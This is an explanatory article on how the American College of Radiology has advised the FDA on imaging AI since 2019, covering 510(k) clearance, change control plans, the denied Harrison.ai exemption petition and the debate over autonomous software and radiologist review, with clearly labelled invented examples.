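# The American College of Radiology and FDA regulation of imaging AI

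## What does the FDA review in imaging AI, and how does the American College of Radiology take part?

The American College of Radiology (ACR) is the main professional body of US radiologists, the physicians who interpret X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It now allows the sale of well over a thousand devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), most of them for imaging. Since 2019 the ACR has advised the FDA on this software through letters, workshop talks and testimony. Most of the advice concerns how far a company may change its software after FDA review, whether the software may work without a radiologist, and who should monitor its accuracy once hospitals use it.

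### When software is a medical device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whether it uses a neural network or a hand-written formula. Regulators call a program software as a medical device (SaMD) if it meets this test by itself, without being part of a scanner or other machine. In 2016 Congress removed some software from the FDA's authority, including administrative programs and certain tools that advise clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA therefore regulates most AI that works on the images themselves.

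The FDA does not review much of the other AI in a hospital. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Testimony to FDA DHAC on GenAI Oversight* (2025) gives two examples of generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. A chatbot that schedules patients falls outside the FDA's jurisdiction, while software that drafts a radiology report from a patient's scan would probably fall inside it. One underlying model could do both jobs, and the ACR expected that it would be hard to tell which of the model's functions count as medical devices. In a February 2026 letter to the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, the American College of Radiology (2026) wrote that many AI features sit inside electronic health record systems, where no agency in the department regulates them as devices.

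### The routes to market

The FDA's requirements for a device depend on its class. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, describes the statutory scheme. Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for one particular type of device, and enough is known about these devices for the FDA to write them. Class III devices are those for which even special controls might not give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and which support life, matter substantially to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk.

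Special controls can include performance standards, monitoring after sale, patient registries and guidelines. They apply to a device type, so every company selling that type has to meet them. For some software that finds or diagnoses lesions, the controls require a reader study, which tests whether clinicians interpret images better with the software than without it. The ACR's proposals often amount to asking the FDA to add or drop a special control, and reader studies are among those the ACR would drop.

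Most imaging devices are in class II and reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and must show that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also use either the same technology or a different one that raises no new kind of safety question and performs as safely and effectively. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the FDA makes this comparison for a specific indication for use. Buyers need to know that indication, because clearance to look for nodules on adult chest CT scans, for example, is not evidence of how well the device works in children.

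If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency adds a new device type and its special controls to the regulations. Later products can then use the first one as their predicate and go through 510(k). The FDA created several radiology AI device types this way. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for class III devices and requires the maker to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials.

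Almost all AI devices go through 510(k). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,553 AI devices with 510(k) clearance in September 2026, compared with 40 through De Novo and 21 with premarket approval.

FDA clearance leaves much unknown about whether a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a federal trials register and the medical literature for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The search would have missed tests that companies did not make public, and it would be unreasonable to expect a mortality trial for software that sharpens images. Still, a hospital that buys a cleared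 product usually knows something about its accuracy but very little about its effect on patients. This is a large part of why the ACR cares about what happens after clearance.

### Detection, diagnosis and triage

The ACR's dealings with the FDA centre on computer-aided (CAD) devices, which differ in what they give the radiologist.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places on an image that may be abnormal. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes recent software that locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and leaves the radiologist to decide what they are. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterizes a finding that has already been located. A radiologist who has spotted a mass on a breast MRI might use it to estimate how likely the mass is to be cancer. The regulations also have a combined type, CADe/x, for software that does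 both.

Computer-aided triage (CADt) software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. For example, it can check each head CT scan for bleeding inside the skull and, if it detects a possible bleed, alert the radiologist or move the scan up the queue. In its December 2025 comments on measuring AI performance, the American College of Radiology (2025) listed this kind of bleeding and blood clots in the lungs among time-sensitive findings. When triage software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its usual place in the queue, so a radiologist still reads it, but later than if it had been flagged. The harm is different when a detection device fails to mark a finding, because the radiologist is then less likely to look twice at that spot.

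Across all of these categories, an algorithm can be locked or adaptive. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker issues an update. An adaptive algorithm keeps changing as it learns from new data, so two hospitals that bought the same product could be running different versions a year later. The FDA's review fits locked algorithms much better, because the agency examines one version at one point in time. When the FDA held its first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, it had authorized nearly 1,000 AI devices, and MedTech Dive reported that none used adaptive or generative AI. As of September 2026, according to Mesko, still no authorized device used generative AI or a large language model. Locked software also changes whenever its maker retrains it. The FDA accommodates changes mainly through predetermined change control plans, which let a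 company make changes that the agency has reviewed in advance.

### How many devices, and how many in radiology

The latest count, by Mesko in September 2026, is 1,614 AI devices. The FDA classifies 1,230 of them (76%) under radiology and 154 under cardiovascular, the second-largest category. In January 2025, the American College of Radiology put radiology's share at over 75% of about 1,000 devices, so the list has grown by more than half while radiology's share has barely changed.

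Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that radiology's share of authorizations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025. They counted 331 authorizations across all specialties in 2025. At the 2023–2025 share, roughly 255 of those would have been in radiology, or about one every working day.

Lee and Youn counted authorizations, so a new version of an old product counts again if it went through its own submission. The FDA describes its list as not exhaustive. "Radiology" in these figures refers to the FDA panel responsible for the device, not the people who use it. Lee and Youn give the example of an imaging triage tool whose results are acted on mainly by emergency physicians or neurologists. The ACR represents the largest group of users of these devices, but not all of them.

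A study by Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, summarized in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, identified 740 companies with an FDA-authorized AI device. Of these, 502 had exactly one, so much of the industry has been through FDA authorization of an AI device only once.

### The College and its Data Science Institute

The ACR has more than 40,000 members. Besides diagnostic radiologists they include interventional radiologists, who treat patients under image guidance, as well as radiation oncologists, nuclear medicine physicians and medical physicists. In 2017 it founded the Data Science Institute to work on AI, and the institute's staff and physician leaders have carried much of the ACR's case to the FDA. Its main programmes, apart from Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports, are these:

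- Define-AI publishes descriptions of clinical tasks that radiologists would find useful, for developers to build towards.
- AI Central is an online catalogue of FDA-cleared imaging AI, which radiologists can consult before buying.
- ARCH-AI recognizes imaging practices that attest to following good practice in governing their AI.

These programmes rely on the FDA and on each other. AI Central takes most of its basic information from the summaries that the FDA publishes after each 510(k) clearance, as the American College of Radiology (2026) noted in its comments on a petition to exempt some devices from that process. Practices in ARCH-AI promise to join Assess-AI if feasible.

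The ACR's members use imaging AI products, are not paid specifically for checking and monitoring them, and could lose work to software that needs no radiologist. The ACR runs a registry that it has asked the FDA to accept as a model for mandatory monitoring. It is also developing an accreditation programme for practices that use AI.

### How outside advice reaches the FDA

Anyone may comment when the FDA opens a docket, a public file on a particular question. In the petition just mentioned, Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology AI, asked the FDA to let companies with a suitable earlier clearance sell certain new CAD devices without a 510(k). The agency published the request in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The ACR asked its members for input in early January and filed its comments on 24 February. By law, the FDA must publish its decision within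 120 days of such a notice, and a petition counts as granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days of receiving it.

Other dockets are slower and commit the FDA to less. Some concern draft guidance. In April 2025, for example, the American College of Radiology (2025) commented on a draft about managing AI devices over their whole life. Others concern discussion papers, in which the FDA only asks questions. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published one on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. The American College of Radiology told its members that the paper was neither a rule nor a policy proposal.

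Public workshops let the FDA hear from clinicians and companies before it drafts anything. The most important one for radiologists, on AI in radiological imaging, took place in February 2020, and the agency took written comments afterwards. Advisory committees are more formal: the FDA appoints outside experts, who hear presentations and discuss the agency's questions in public. The ACR had no vote on the Digital Health Advisory Committee when it first met in November 2024, but Bizzo (2024) presented slides for the ACR about ARCH-AI and Assess-AI, titled *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*. In October 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024) also announced that it had joined an FDA pilot programme that gives device developers early advice on evidence, clinical practice and payment.

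None of this binds the FDA. Committee recommendations are advisory, the agency weighs comments, and it decides for itself whether a 510(k) is necessary when it receives a petition like Harrison.ai's. It could hardly follow every recommendation anyway, because stakeholders disagree. After the November 2024 meeting, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the ACR wanted the agency to update its pathways. The FDA was still asking questions in the discussion paper that drew on that meeting, which came out 21 months later.

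The ACR's main filings on imaging AI since 2019 are as follows.

| Date | Occasion | Co-signers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | FDA discussion paper on changes to AI software after clearance | Not confirmed |
| June 2020 | FDA workshop on AI in radiological imaging | Radiological Society of North America |
| March 2021 | Federal proposal to exempt certain devices from 510(k) | Not confirmed |
| November 2021 | FDA workshop on the transparency of AI devices | Not confirmed |
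| July 2023 | FDA draft guidance on predetermined change control plans | Not confirmed |
| November 2024 and January 2025 | Digital Health Advisory Committee meeting on generative AI (talk, then written comments) | None |
| April 2025 | FDA draft guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle | None |
| December 2025 | FDA request for comment on measuring AI performance in clinical use | None |
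| February 2026 | Harrison.ai petition for a partial exemption from 510(k) | None |
| October 2026 | FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices | Not confirmed |

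## When may AI software be changed or released without a new FDA review?

Companies that sell imaging AI want to keep changing it as they collect more training data and their customers buy new scanners that produce slightly different images. Before releasing a change, a company has to work out whether its existing 510(k) clearance still covers the product. Under the FDA's general guidance on software, the company may need a new 510(k) if the change could cause significant harm in a new way, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects how the device performs clinically. Retraining a model is usually meant to change how it performs, so this rule covers a lot of routine work on AI.

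### The 2019 proposal

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, offered a way around this. A company could ask the agency to review its future changes along with the original product. Its submission would have two extra parts:

- In the pre-specifications, the company lists the changes it expects to make. The FDA compared this to drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original device.
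- In the algorithm change protocol, the company sets out, step by step, the data and procedures it will use to make those changes and to keep the device safe and effective.

Once the FDA had accepted both parts, a company would only have to document a change that fell within them and keep the record on file. A change outside them would generally need a new submission, although the FDA suggested a shorter "focused review" for revising the plan when the intended use stayed the same. In return, the company would monitor the software in use, tell users about updates and report to the FDA periodically.

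The FDA sorted changes into three kinds. A company might improve the software's performance, for example by retraining it on more mammograms. It might change the inputs, for example by making the software work with CT scanners from additional manufacturers. Or it might change the intended use. The FDA thought a plan could cover some changes of this third kind, such as extending a device from adults to children, or moving it from identifying early signs of a disease to helping make a definitive diagnosis. But a plan could not cover a large increase in risk. For example, a company with a plan for software that tracks the healing of scars could not use that plan to start diagnosing melanoma.

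On 3 June 2019, the ACR filed comments on the framework, among more than 100 sets the FDA received (Mulero, 2019, *Industry Groups Question Aspects of CDRH’s AI/ML-Based SaMD Framework*). A year later, it wrote a joint letter about the framework with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), an international society of radiologists and other imaging professionals. The two organizations doubted that the FDA could assure the safety of continuously adaptive algorithms without physician oversight and real-time monitoring, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2020). They also wanted companies to test algorithms on varied data from several sites, so that the results would hold across different patients, scanners and imaging protocols.

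### From proposal to guidance

The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry out the idea in full. It kept the idea in its 2021 action plan for AI, and in December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023, which Baumhardt, Won and Javitt (2023) called "long-awaited", and the final version in December 2024.

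The draft kept the two parts from 2019 and added a third, an assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes and of how the company would reduce the risks. Regulators in Canada and the United Kingdom worked with the FDA on shared principles. Health Canada's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* describes a plan with the same three parts. IMDRF (2026), a forum of national device regulators, has since published its own document on PCCPs.

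The draft was also more cautious about intended use. In its July 2023 comments, the American College of Radiology summarized the changes the FDA thought suitable: improvements in measured performance, changes to the devices that supply the input, and limited changes in use, such as use in a particular group of patients. The ACR generally supported this. It thought, for example, that children might get access to suitable AI sooner, but it asked the FDA for three things.

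The ACR did not want companies to be able to use a plan to lower the qualifications required of users, for instance by giving non-experts a tool that the FDA had reviewed for expert physicians. It also wanted users to report problems to manufacturers, including problems too minor to trigger the FDA's mandatory injury and malfunction reports.

Second, the ACR asked for manufacturers and regulators to monitor real-world performance after a change, and to let hospitals see the data before they decide whether to adopt a new version. It suggested its own Assess-AI registry as one way to do this.

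The third concerned what it called "local conditions", meaning what a site must have in place before using an improved version. The ACR wanted a central public list of these conditions, either in the FDA's databases or in a medical society's catalogue such as its own AI Central.

According to the ACR's later comments, little of this became mandatory. In April 2025, four months after the final PCCP guidance, the ACR commented on a separate draft about managing AI devices over their whole life. It complained that FDA summaries still described intended users with vague terms such as "healthcare professional", that monitoring was still typically optional, and that 510(k) summaries were still the main public source of information about a device. Part of the trouble is that guidance is not binding, so the FDA can use it to recommend monitoring but would normally need a special control to require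 it. In 2026, the ACR mostly requested special controls.

In its April 2025 letter, the ACR also said that the FDA's guidance on changes gave "minimal insight" into how to manage a device over its life once the manufacturer had changed it under a plan. This is a problem for a hospital that has spent weeks testing version 1 on its own patients and then receives version 2, which no FDA reviewer has examined and which has no new 510(k) summary. In its December 2025 comments, the ACR said that a new model version needs a new assessment and that monitoring databases must record which version was running.

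The 2025 draft also left out adaptive AI, covering only improvements that the manufacturer locks before release. The ACR asked the FDA to address systems that keep evolving as new data comes in, including how to validate them continuously. The FDA had written its 2019 paper largely with such systems in mind. Since then, it has built a way to replace one locked version with another, which is useful but doesn't settle how to regulate adaptive systems.

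### An invented example

The product and all the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung nodules on adult chest CT scans. The FDA cleared it for radiologists to use with scanners from two manufacturers. In the company's tests, it found 90% of nodules and made an average of 1.5 false marks per scan. The company expected some customers to buy scanners from a third manufacturer, so its original 510(k) included a plan to retrain the model on images from those scanners.

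In the plan, the company commits to testing the retrained model on 400 nodules imaged with the new scanners, at several hospitals, in patients whose scans it did not use for training. It will release the new version only if all of these hold:

- On the new scanners, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of nodules found) is at least 85%.
- On the new scanners, the software makes no more than 2 false marks per scan on average.
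- On the original test scans, sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the old 90%.

The retrained model finds 364 of the 400 nodules (91%), and the lower bound of the confidence interval is about 88%. It makes 1.6 false marks per scan, and it finds 89% of the nodules on the original test scans. It passes, so the company can release it without a new 510(k).

Suppose sensitivity on the original scans had dropped to 86%. The model would still work well on the new scanners, but it would fail the third test, so the company could not release it under the plan. Retraining can improve a model's performance on new images while making it worse on old ones. Without the third test, hospitals that never bought the new scanner could end up with a worse product.

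| Change | Allowed under this plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for the third manufacturer's scanners, all tests passed | Yes | The company specified the change and the tests in advance |
| The same retraining, with 86% sensitivity on the original scans | No | The model fails the third test |
| Use in children | No | The FDA can accept a planned extension to children, but this company did not propose one or say how it would test it |
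| Adding a score for how likely each nodule is to be cancer | No | The software would now diagnose as well as detect |
| Sale to clinicians who do not interpret CT scans | No | The intended user changes, and none of the tests involve such users |

The ACR cares most about the last row. If the company began selling to urgent-care doctors, the model would still find 91% of nodules, and every test in the plan would give the same result as before. But a radiologist reads the whole scan and may find the other 9% without a mark, while a doctor who depends on the marks probably won't. In its 2019 paper, the FDA treated the intended user as part of the intended use, so a change of user is a different kind of change from a new scanner. A company might still try to list the new users in its plan from the start. The ACR's first request in 2023 was, in effect, that the FDA refuse such a plan.

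### Releasing new products without a 510(k)

A PCCP applies only to a product that the FDA has already reviewed. Two other proposals would have let companies sell new imaging AI without a 510(k).

The first proposal came from the outgoing health secretary in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. It would have permanently exempted several types of device from FDA review, including AI for triage, detection and diagnosis. The ACR, the RSNA and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine urged the Department of Health and Human Services to reject it. The ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) objected that the FDA had had little involvement and that the proposal contradicted the agency's own plans. The societies' letter, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Associations Express Concern About AI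 Proposal*, suggested that the FDA improve its review instead, for example by requiring validation at multiple sites. The exemption never took effect, but the ACR's board chair, Howard Fleishon, wanted the objections on record "in case the proposal resurfaces".

A narrower version resurfaced in October 2025, when Harrison.ai filed its petition. It covered four types of CAD device: detection, diagnosis, combined detection and diagnosis, and triage. According to the Federal Register notice, the petition would let a company skip the 510(k) for a new triage device if it already had clearance for another triage device. For the other three types, clearance for a device of any one type would be enough to skip the 510(k) for new devices of all three. So a company with a cleared detection device could have marketed a diagnostic one without a new 510(k).

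The exemption would also require companies to keep meeting all existing special controls and to maintain a quality system. They would therefore run much the same tests as before and keep the results on file, but the FDA would no longer examine those results before sale. Harrison.ai also proposed new special controls that would require companies to have a plan for monitoring the device after sale, a way to export its results, and instructions that users could open from within the software. Companies could sell only to sites that trained their staff on the device and identified which users could interpret the images without it.

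To decide whether a class II device needs a 510(k), the FDA generally considers whether the device has a history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established, whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, and whether changes could put the device in a different class. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists readily notice harmful changes because they look at the same images the software analyzes. It also argued that experience with one of the device types is relevant to the others because they have similar special controls.

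There is a reasonable case for the trade Harrison.ai proposed. A test before sale can't show how software will perform at a particular hospital two years later, and the petition would have made companies plan for that. RSNA (2026) opposed the petition but accepted that it had identified "legitimate challenges". It also wrote that many radiology practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. Those practices are presumably using products that went through FDA review.

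### The College's conditions

The American College of Radiology (ACR) had opposed the 2021 proposal outright. In response to Harrison.ai's petition, it told the FDA what to require if it granted a modified version, but did not say whether the FDA should grant one. The petition borrowed a good deal from the ACR, which acknowledged that Harrison.ai had quoted many of its positions accurately. In April 2025, the ACR had itself suggested that the FDA could ask for less evidence before sale in exchange for suitable monitoring afterwards.

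The members the ACR consulted were more worried than that suggests. They doubted that one clearance proved much about a company's quality system across all CAD technologies. They expected new products to arrive faster than the FDA could find and correct problems. They thought the unpaid work of checking these products would fall on hospitals and practices, and that small practices would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

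Many of the ACR's conditions limited who could use the exemption. A company would need an earlier clearance for the same type of device, so a clearance for detection software would not count towards diagnostic software. The earlier product would also have to use technology with a similar risk profile. A company with clearance for a conventional neural network that did one narrow task could not use it to release a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new product did a similarly narrow task. The ACR worried that companies would otherwise file "strategic" 510(k)s, getting a simple product cleared so they could release a harder one without a new review.

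The experience would also have to be relevant to the type of imaging. Clearance for a detection device on chest X-rays, which are two-dimensional, would not cover one for three-dimensional chest CT. The ACR was willing to let a company move from chest CT to CT of the abdomen and pelvis, reasoning that its experience managing risk would transfer. This is hard to reconcile with the members' comment, in the same letter, that different body areas raise distinct technical and clinical issues. A company that can detect lung nodules still has to learn what a liver lesion looks like and which benign findings its model wrongly flags as one.

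The ACR also wanted to limit the exemption to the six product codes in the petition, or fewer. Product codes are the FDA's labels for subtypes of device. The FDA assigns the code in a 510(k), but a company using the exemption would choose its own, so the ACR asked the FDA to require a short justification and verify the choice. Exempt devices would have no 510(k) summaries, so the ACR proposed public summaries of each device on the FDA's website or a third-party site such as AI Central. It also wanted wider use of confidential files in which companies would give the FDA much of the evidence they would otherwise have put in a 510(k). Its other conditions included audits, a possible delay until companies had adjusted to the FDA's new quality rules of February 2026, and compulsory participation in a national registry.

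If the FDA had adopted all of this, companies would have saved less than Harrison.ai hoped, because they would have prepared much of the same paperwork and taken on new duties after sale. But being able to start selling without waiting for the FDA to decide would still have been an important gain.

The RSNA thought that no set of conditions based on a company's record could work. How well a model performs depends on its training data, the patients, the type of scan and the clinical workflow, so a company's good mammography product is no evidence that its lung nodule product will be good. It added that radiology AI can miss a finding or put a scan in the wrong place in the queue without anyone noticing, whereas a broken machine is usually obvious. The RSNA proposed instead to strengthen PCCPs and make them mandatory, with detailed version histories, continued access to old versions, and a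 way for radiologists as well as vendors to report problems directly to the FDA. It did not explain what a mandatory plan would contain for a company that planned no changes.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The FDA's main objection was that clearance of one device does not show that the company is good at developing such devices, or that it will follow the same process next time. As evidence, the agency reviewed the 510(k)s it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years and found that it had put every one of them on hold at some point. The reasons in each case included deficiencies in the company's performance testing or in the results. Many of these companies already had authorization for another CAD device.

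This finding is good evidence against the petition's central assumption, since experience did not keep anyone from submitting a deficient file. It is weaker evidence about harm, because a hold means the FDA wants more from the company before it decides, and all of these devices eventually got clearance. Some deficiencies may have been gaps in the explanation of a sound test, while others may have been results too poor to accept. The finding also covers just one product code.

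The FDA also rejected the grouping of device types, because testing whether software finds abnormalities requires different methods from testing whether it scores a given finding correctly. It added that a company moving between clinical uses may need different expertise and different ways of collecting data and establishing the correct answer. The ACR's same-type rule would have met the first objection, but the second counts against the ACR's allowance for moving from chest CT to abdominal CT.

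Harrison.ai wanted each manufacturer to judge the risk of its own device and choose a matching plan for monitoring it after sale, but the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans. The agency also did not accept that radiologists would readily spot a device's errors once it was in use.

The FDA suggested that companies use PCCPs to achieve some of the petition's aims, and that they discuss their plans with the agency before submitting them. A PCCP is a workable alternative for the company in the invented example if it wants to keep improving its lung-nodule detector. If the company also wants to sell a liver-lesion detector, it will need another 510(k), because a PCCP for the first product won't cover the second.

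## Does a radiologist have to check what the AI says?

The FDA turned down Harrison.ai's petition partly because it doubted that radiologists would readily notice a device's mistakes. The ACR's case against autonomous AI depends on radiologists noticing such mistakes. Autonomous AI is software whose output affects a patient's care without review by a qualified clinician. The ACR made its case in 2020, after several speakers at an FDA workshop suggested ways to authorize software that works without a radiologist.

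### The February 2020 workshop

The FDA held a public workshop on 25 and 26 February 2020 to identify the benefits and risks of AI in imaging and to discuss how to validate software that automates part of the work, according to its *Public Workshop* (2020) page. The agency wrote that such software had mostly supported radiologists until then, but newer products could do certain tasks on their own. It had higher expectations for the safety and effectiveness of devices that might bypass human review.

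The first day was about software that triages, detects or diagnoses. The speakers included radiologists, FDA staff and people from companies such as IBM Watson Health Imaging and MaxQ AI. Michael Abramoff, the founder of IDx, spoke about lessons from using autonomous AI in practice. In 2018 the FDA had authorized his company's software to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a specialist's review, so the agency had already accepted autonomous AI for one narrow task. Laura Coombs of the ACR and Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of its Data Science Institute, spoke in a session on evaluating imaging AI. The second day covered software that guides a person, possibly a patient at home, through taking an ultrasound image.

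The ACR was worried about two autonomous uses of AI, identifying normal examinations and ruling out critical disease. If software does either without supervision, a radiologist never sees the scans it clears.

### The joint letter

On 30 June 2020, the last day for comments, Howard Fleishon of the ACR and Bruce Haffty of the RSNA asked the FDA to wait.

Their argument started from the variety of equipment. Hospitals own different scanners and use different protocols, so an algorithm will have to process images unlike those it was trained on. Dreyer later told MedTech Dive that his hospital group had 2,000 scanners, no two of them the same. Fleishon and Haffty wrote that no research-based criteria existed for ensuring that an autonomous algorithm would generalize from one clinical site to another, and that many published studies suggested such algorithms often did badly on varied patient populations.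 They also saw no definable way to ensure that an algorithm stayed accurate over the years. According to Oakes (2020) in *Radiologists to FDA*, they concluded that the FDA probably could not provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without stricter testing and surveillance.

According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the letter also said that software that works without a physician should be as safe and effective as one, including in using the available context and noticing secondary findings. This standard is demanding because a radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia may also see a broken rib. Software tested only on pneumonia could match the radiologist on that task and still fall short.

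Suppose, hypothetically, that a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 3,000 are abnormal. Software reports 4,000 as normal with no radiologist involved, and 20 of those are actually abnormal. The software has caught 99.3% of the abnormal X-rays, and one in 200 of its normal reports is wrong. Radiologists also miss abnormalities, so the FDA would want to know how many of the 20 a radiologist would have caught, and how serious they were. If a radiologist would have caught 15, the hospital has saved 4,000 readings but missed 15 more abnormal X-rays than it would have with a radiologist. Those 15 might show old healed fractures or early cancers.

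If the hospital buys new X-ray machines and the software then catches only 98% of abnormal X-rays, it misses 60 instead of 20. Nobody looks at the X-rays it calls normal, so a monitoring system that compares AI output with radiologists' reports has no reports to use. The hospital could ask radiologists to read a random 5% of those X-rays, about 200 images. They would expect to find one error before the change and three after it, too small a difference to tell from chance. A larger sample would work better but save less time. The hospital therefore has good reason to be cautious even about very accurate software, because relying on it removes the usual way of finding out that it has become less accurate.

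Fleishon and Haffty wanted the FDA to hold off on autonomous products until supervised ones were in wider use and their safety was documented. The FDA could then use that experience to design its requirements for autonomous products. Supervised products are no longer rare, but a record of their safety is harder to get. Nobody learns from an AI error if a radiologist corrects it and the hospital does not store the original output.

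The letter did suggest starting with one kind of autonomous software, which looks for undiagnosed chronic disease in scans taken for another reason. For example, it could look for emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in a patient scanned after an accident. Radiologists often see these conditions, but their findings get buried in the report and never reach the patient's problem list. Software could measure them and send the results to the patient's care team through the electronic health record.

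These tools are safer than software that reports normal scans, because a radiologist still reads the scan. If the software misses the emphysema, the patient is no worse off than without it. But false alarms lead to unnecessary tests, and the care team receiving the result often cannot interpret a CT scan. That makes the suggestion hard to reconcile with the rule the ACR proposed five years later.

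### The qualified end user

In its April 2025 letter, the American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote that the person who interprets an AI device's output should be qualified to provide the same service without the device. The ACR calls this person the qualified end user. In 2026 it gave "radiologists or other physicians in imaging specialties" as examples, so the person does not have to be a radiologist.

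A clinician who cannot read the image has nothing to check the AI's output against, which is also why urgent-care doctors were a poor fit for the hypothetical lung-nodule detector. The ACR added that such a clinician would miss subtle inaccuracies in particular, and any gradual loss of accuracy.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) objected to vague descriptions of users in the FDA's public summaries. Some summaries named the "healthcare system" as the user of software whose output appeared to need a specialist. Companies could then sell the product, and hospitals could use it, in ways the FDA's reviewers had not expected. The ACR (2026) thought some of the vagueness came from selling software to a whole hospital system. Many people there may handle the product, including technicians and administrators, but only a few are medically responsible for interpreting its output.

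The ACR commented on the transparency of AI devices in November 2021, after an FDA workshop on the subject. In April 2025 it made detailed requests about model cards, which are short, standardized summaries of an AI model, similar to nutrition labels. It wanted each card to list the qualifications, and possibly the medical specialties, of only the people who interpret the output. It also wanted the card to state, where relevant, whether the company had trained and tested the software on children. Finally, it asked for 510(k) summaries to explain how the manufacturer recommends that a hospital test and monitor the product on site.

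For the invented lung-nodule detector, a card in this style would name physicians who interpret chest CT scans, instead of "healthcare professionals". An urgent-care clinic considering the detector would see that the company had not designed it for them, but could still buy it. To prevent that, the FDA would need something like the sales restriction in Harrison.ai's petition. The ACR supported such a restriction for CAD devices in general.

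### Do qualified users catch the errors?

The ACR used its rule to argue in 2026 that if the users are already experts, the FDA has less need for reader studies and could rely on standalone performance, which is the software's accuracy measured with no clinician involved. It had given other reasons for the same change in January 2025. It thought that reader studies are not very informative when the intended users are so varied and poorly defined, and that the cost of these studies pushes companies towards products that do not require them.

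This is the weakest part of the American College of Radiology's (ACR) case. A radiologist who can read a scan without AI may not read it independently when AI output is on the screen. People tend to accept what an automated system suggests and to search less carefully where it suggests nothing, which is known as automation bias. The ACR acknowledged this problem in its December 2025 comments, writing that fatigue, automation bias, the number of alerts, reading in batches and overnight work all affect how often users override AI.

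In another made-up example, a set of scans contains 1,000 lung nodules. A radiologist working alone finds 850, and the software finds 900. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark from the software and searches the rest of each scan as carefully as before, they will find 85 of the 100 nodules the software missed, for a total of 985. This assumes that the nodules the software misses are no harder for people to see, which is optimistic. If the radiologist looks only at the marks, the total is 900. If they search the rest half-heartedly and find 40 of the 100, the total is 940.

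The radiologist's qualifications and the software's standalone performance are the same in all three cases, so only a test of the two together can tell the cases apart. Even the radiologist who looks only at the marks does better here than one with no software. Automation bias therefore does not make the software useless, but it does mean that the FDA cannot assume the radiologist is a reliable safeguard while dropping the study that would test that assumption. The ACR would rely on local testing and monitoring after sale instead. However, Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, told a meeting that he did not believe any US health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical care, MedTech Dive reported.

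Even an alert expert cannot detect some errors. In its April 2026 decision on the petition, the FDA pointed out that screening mammograms alone often cannot show whether a patient has cancer. A physician may need a biopsy to tell whether a suspicious area marked by the software is a true or false positive. According to Carey's report of the agency's reasoning, the output may already have contributed to a misdiagnosis by the time the answer is known.

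How much the qualified end user helps therefore depends on the error:

| AI error | Can an expert catch it while reading the scan? |
|---|---|
| A normal blood vessel marked as a nodule | Usually, by looking at the image |
| A nodule left unmarked | Only by searching the rest of the scan |
| A benign area on a mammogram marked as suspicious | Often not without a biopsy, according to the FDA |
| A wrong measurement | Sometimes only with manual work that is not feasible in daily practice, according to the American College of Radiology |
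| A wrong score for future risk | Perhaps only by following patients over time, as the ACR also noted |

The ACR's rule works well for the first row and fairly well for the second. For the other rows, an expert is still better than a non-expert, because an expert knows what else to consider and when to doubt a result. But the FDA would need good evidence about the software itself before it is sold, because the user cannot make up for missing evidence.

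### Draft reports and generative AI

Generative AI makes the question of review more pressing because it can write the whole report. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has given breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The designation offers a company closer contact with the agency during development, but it does not permit the company to sell the tool.

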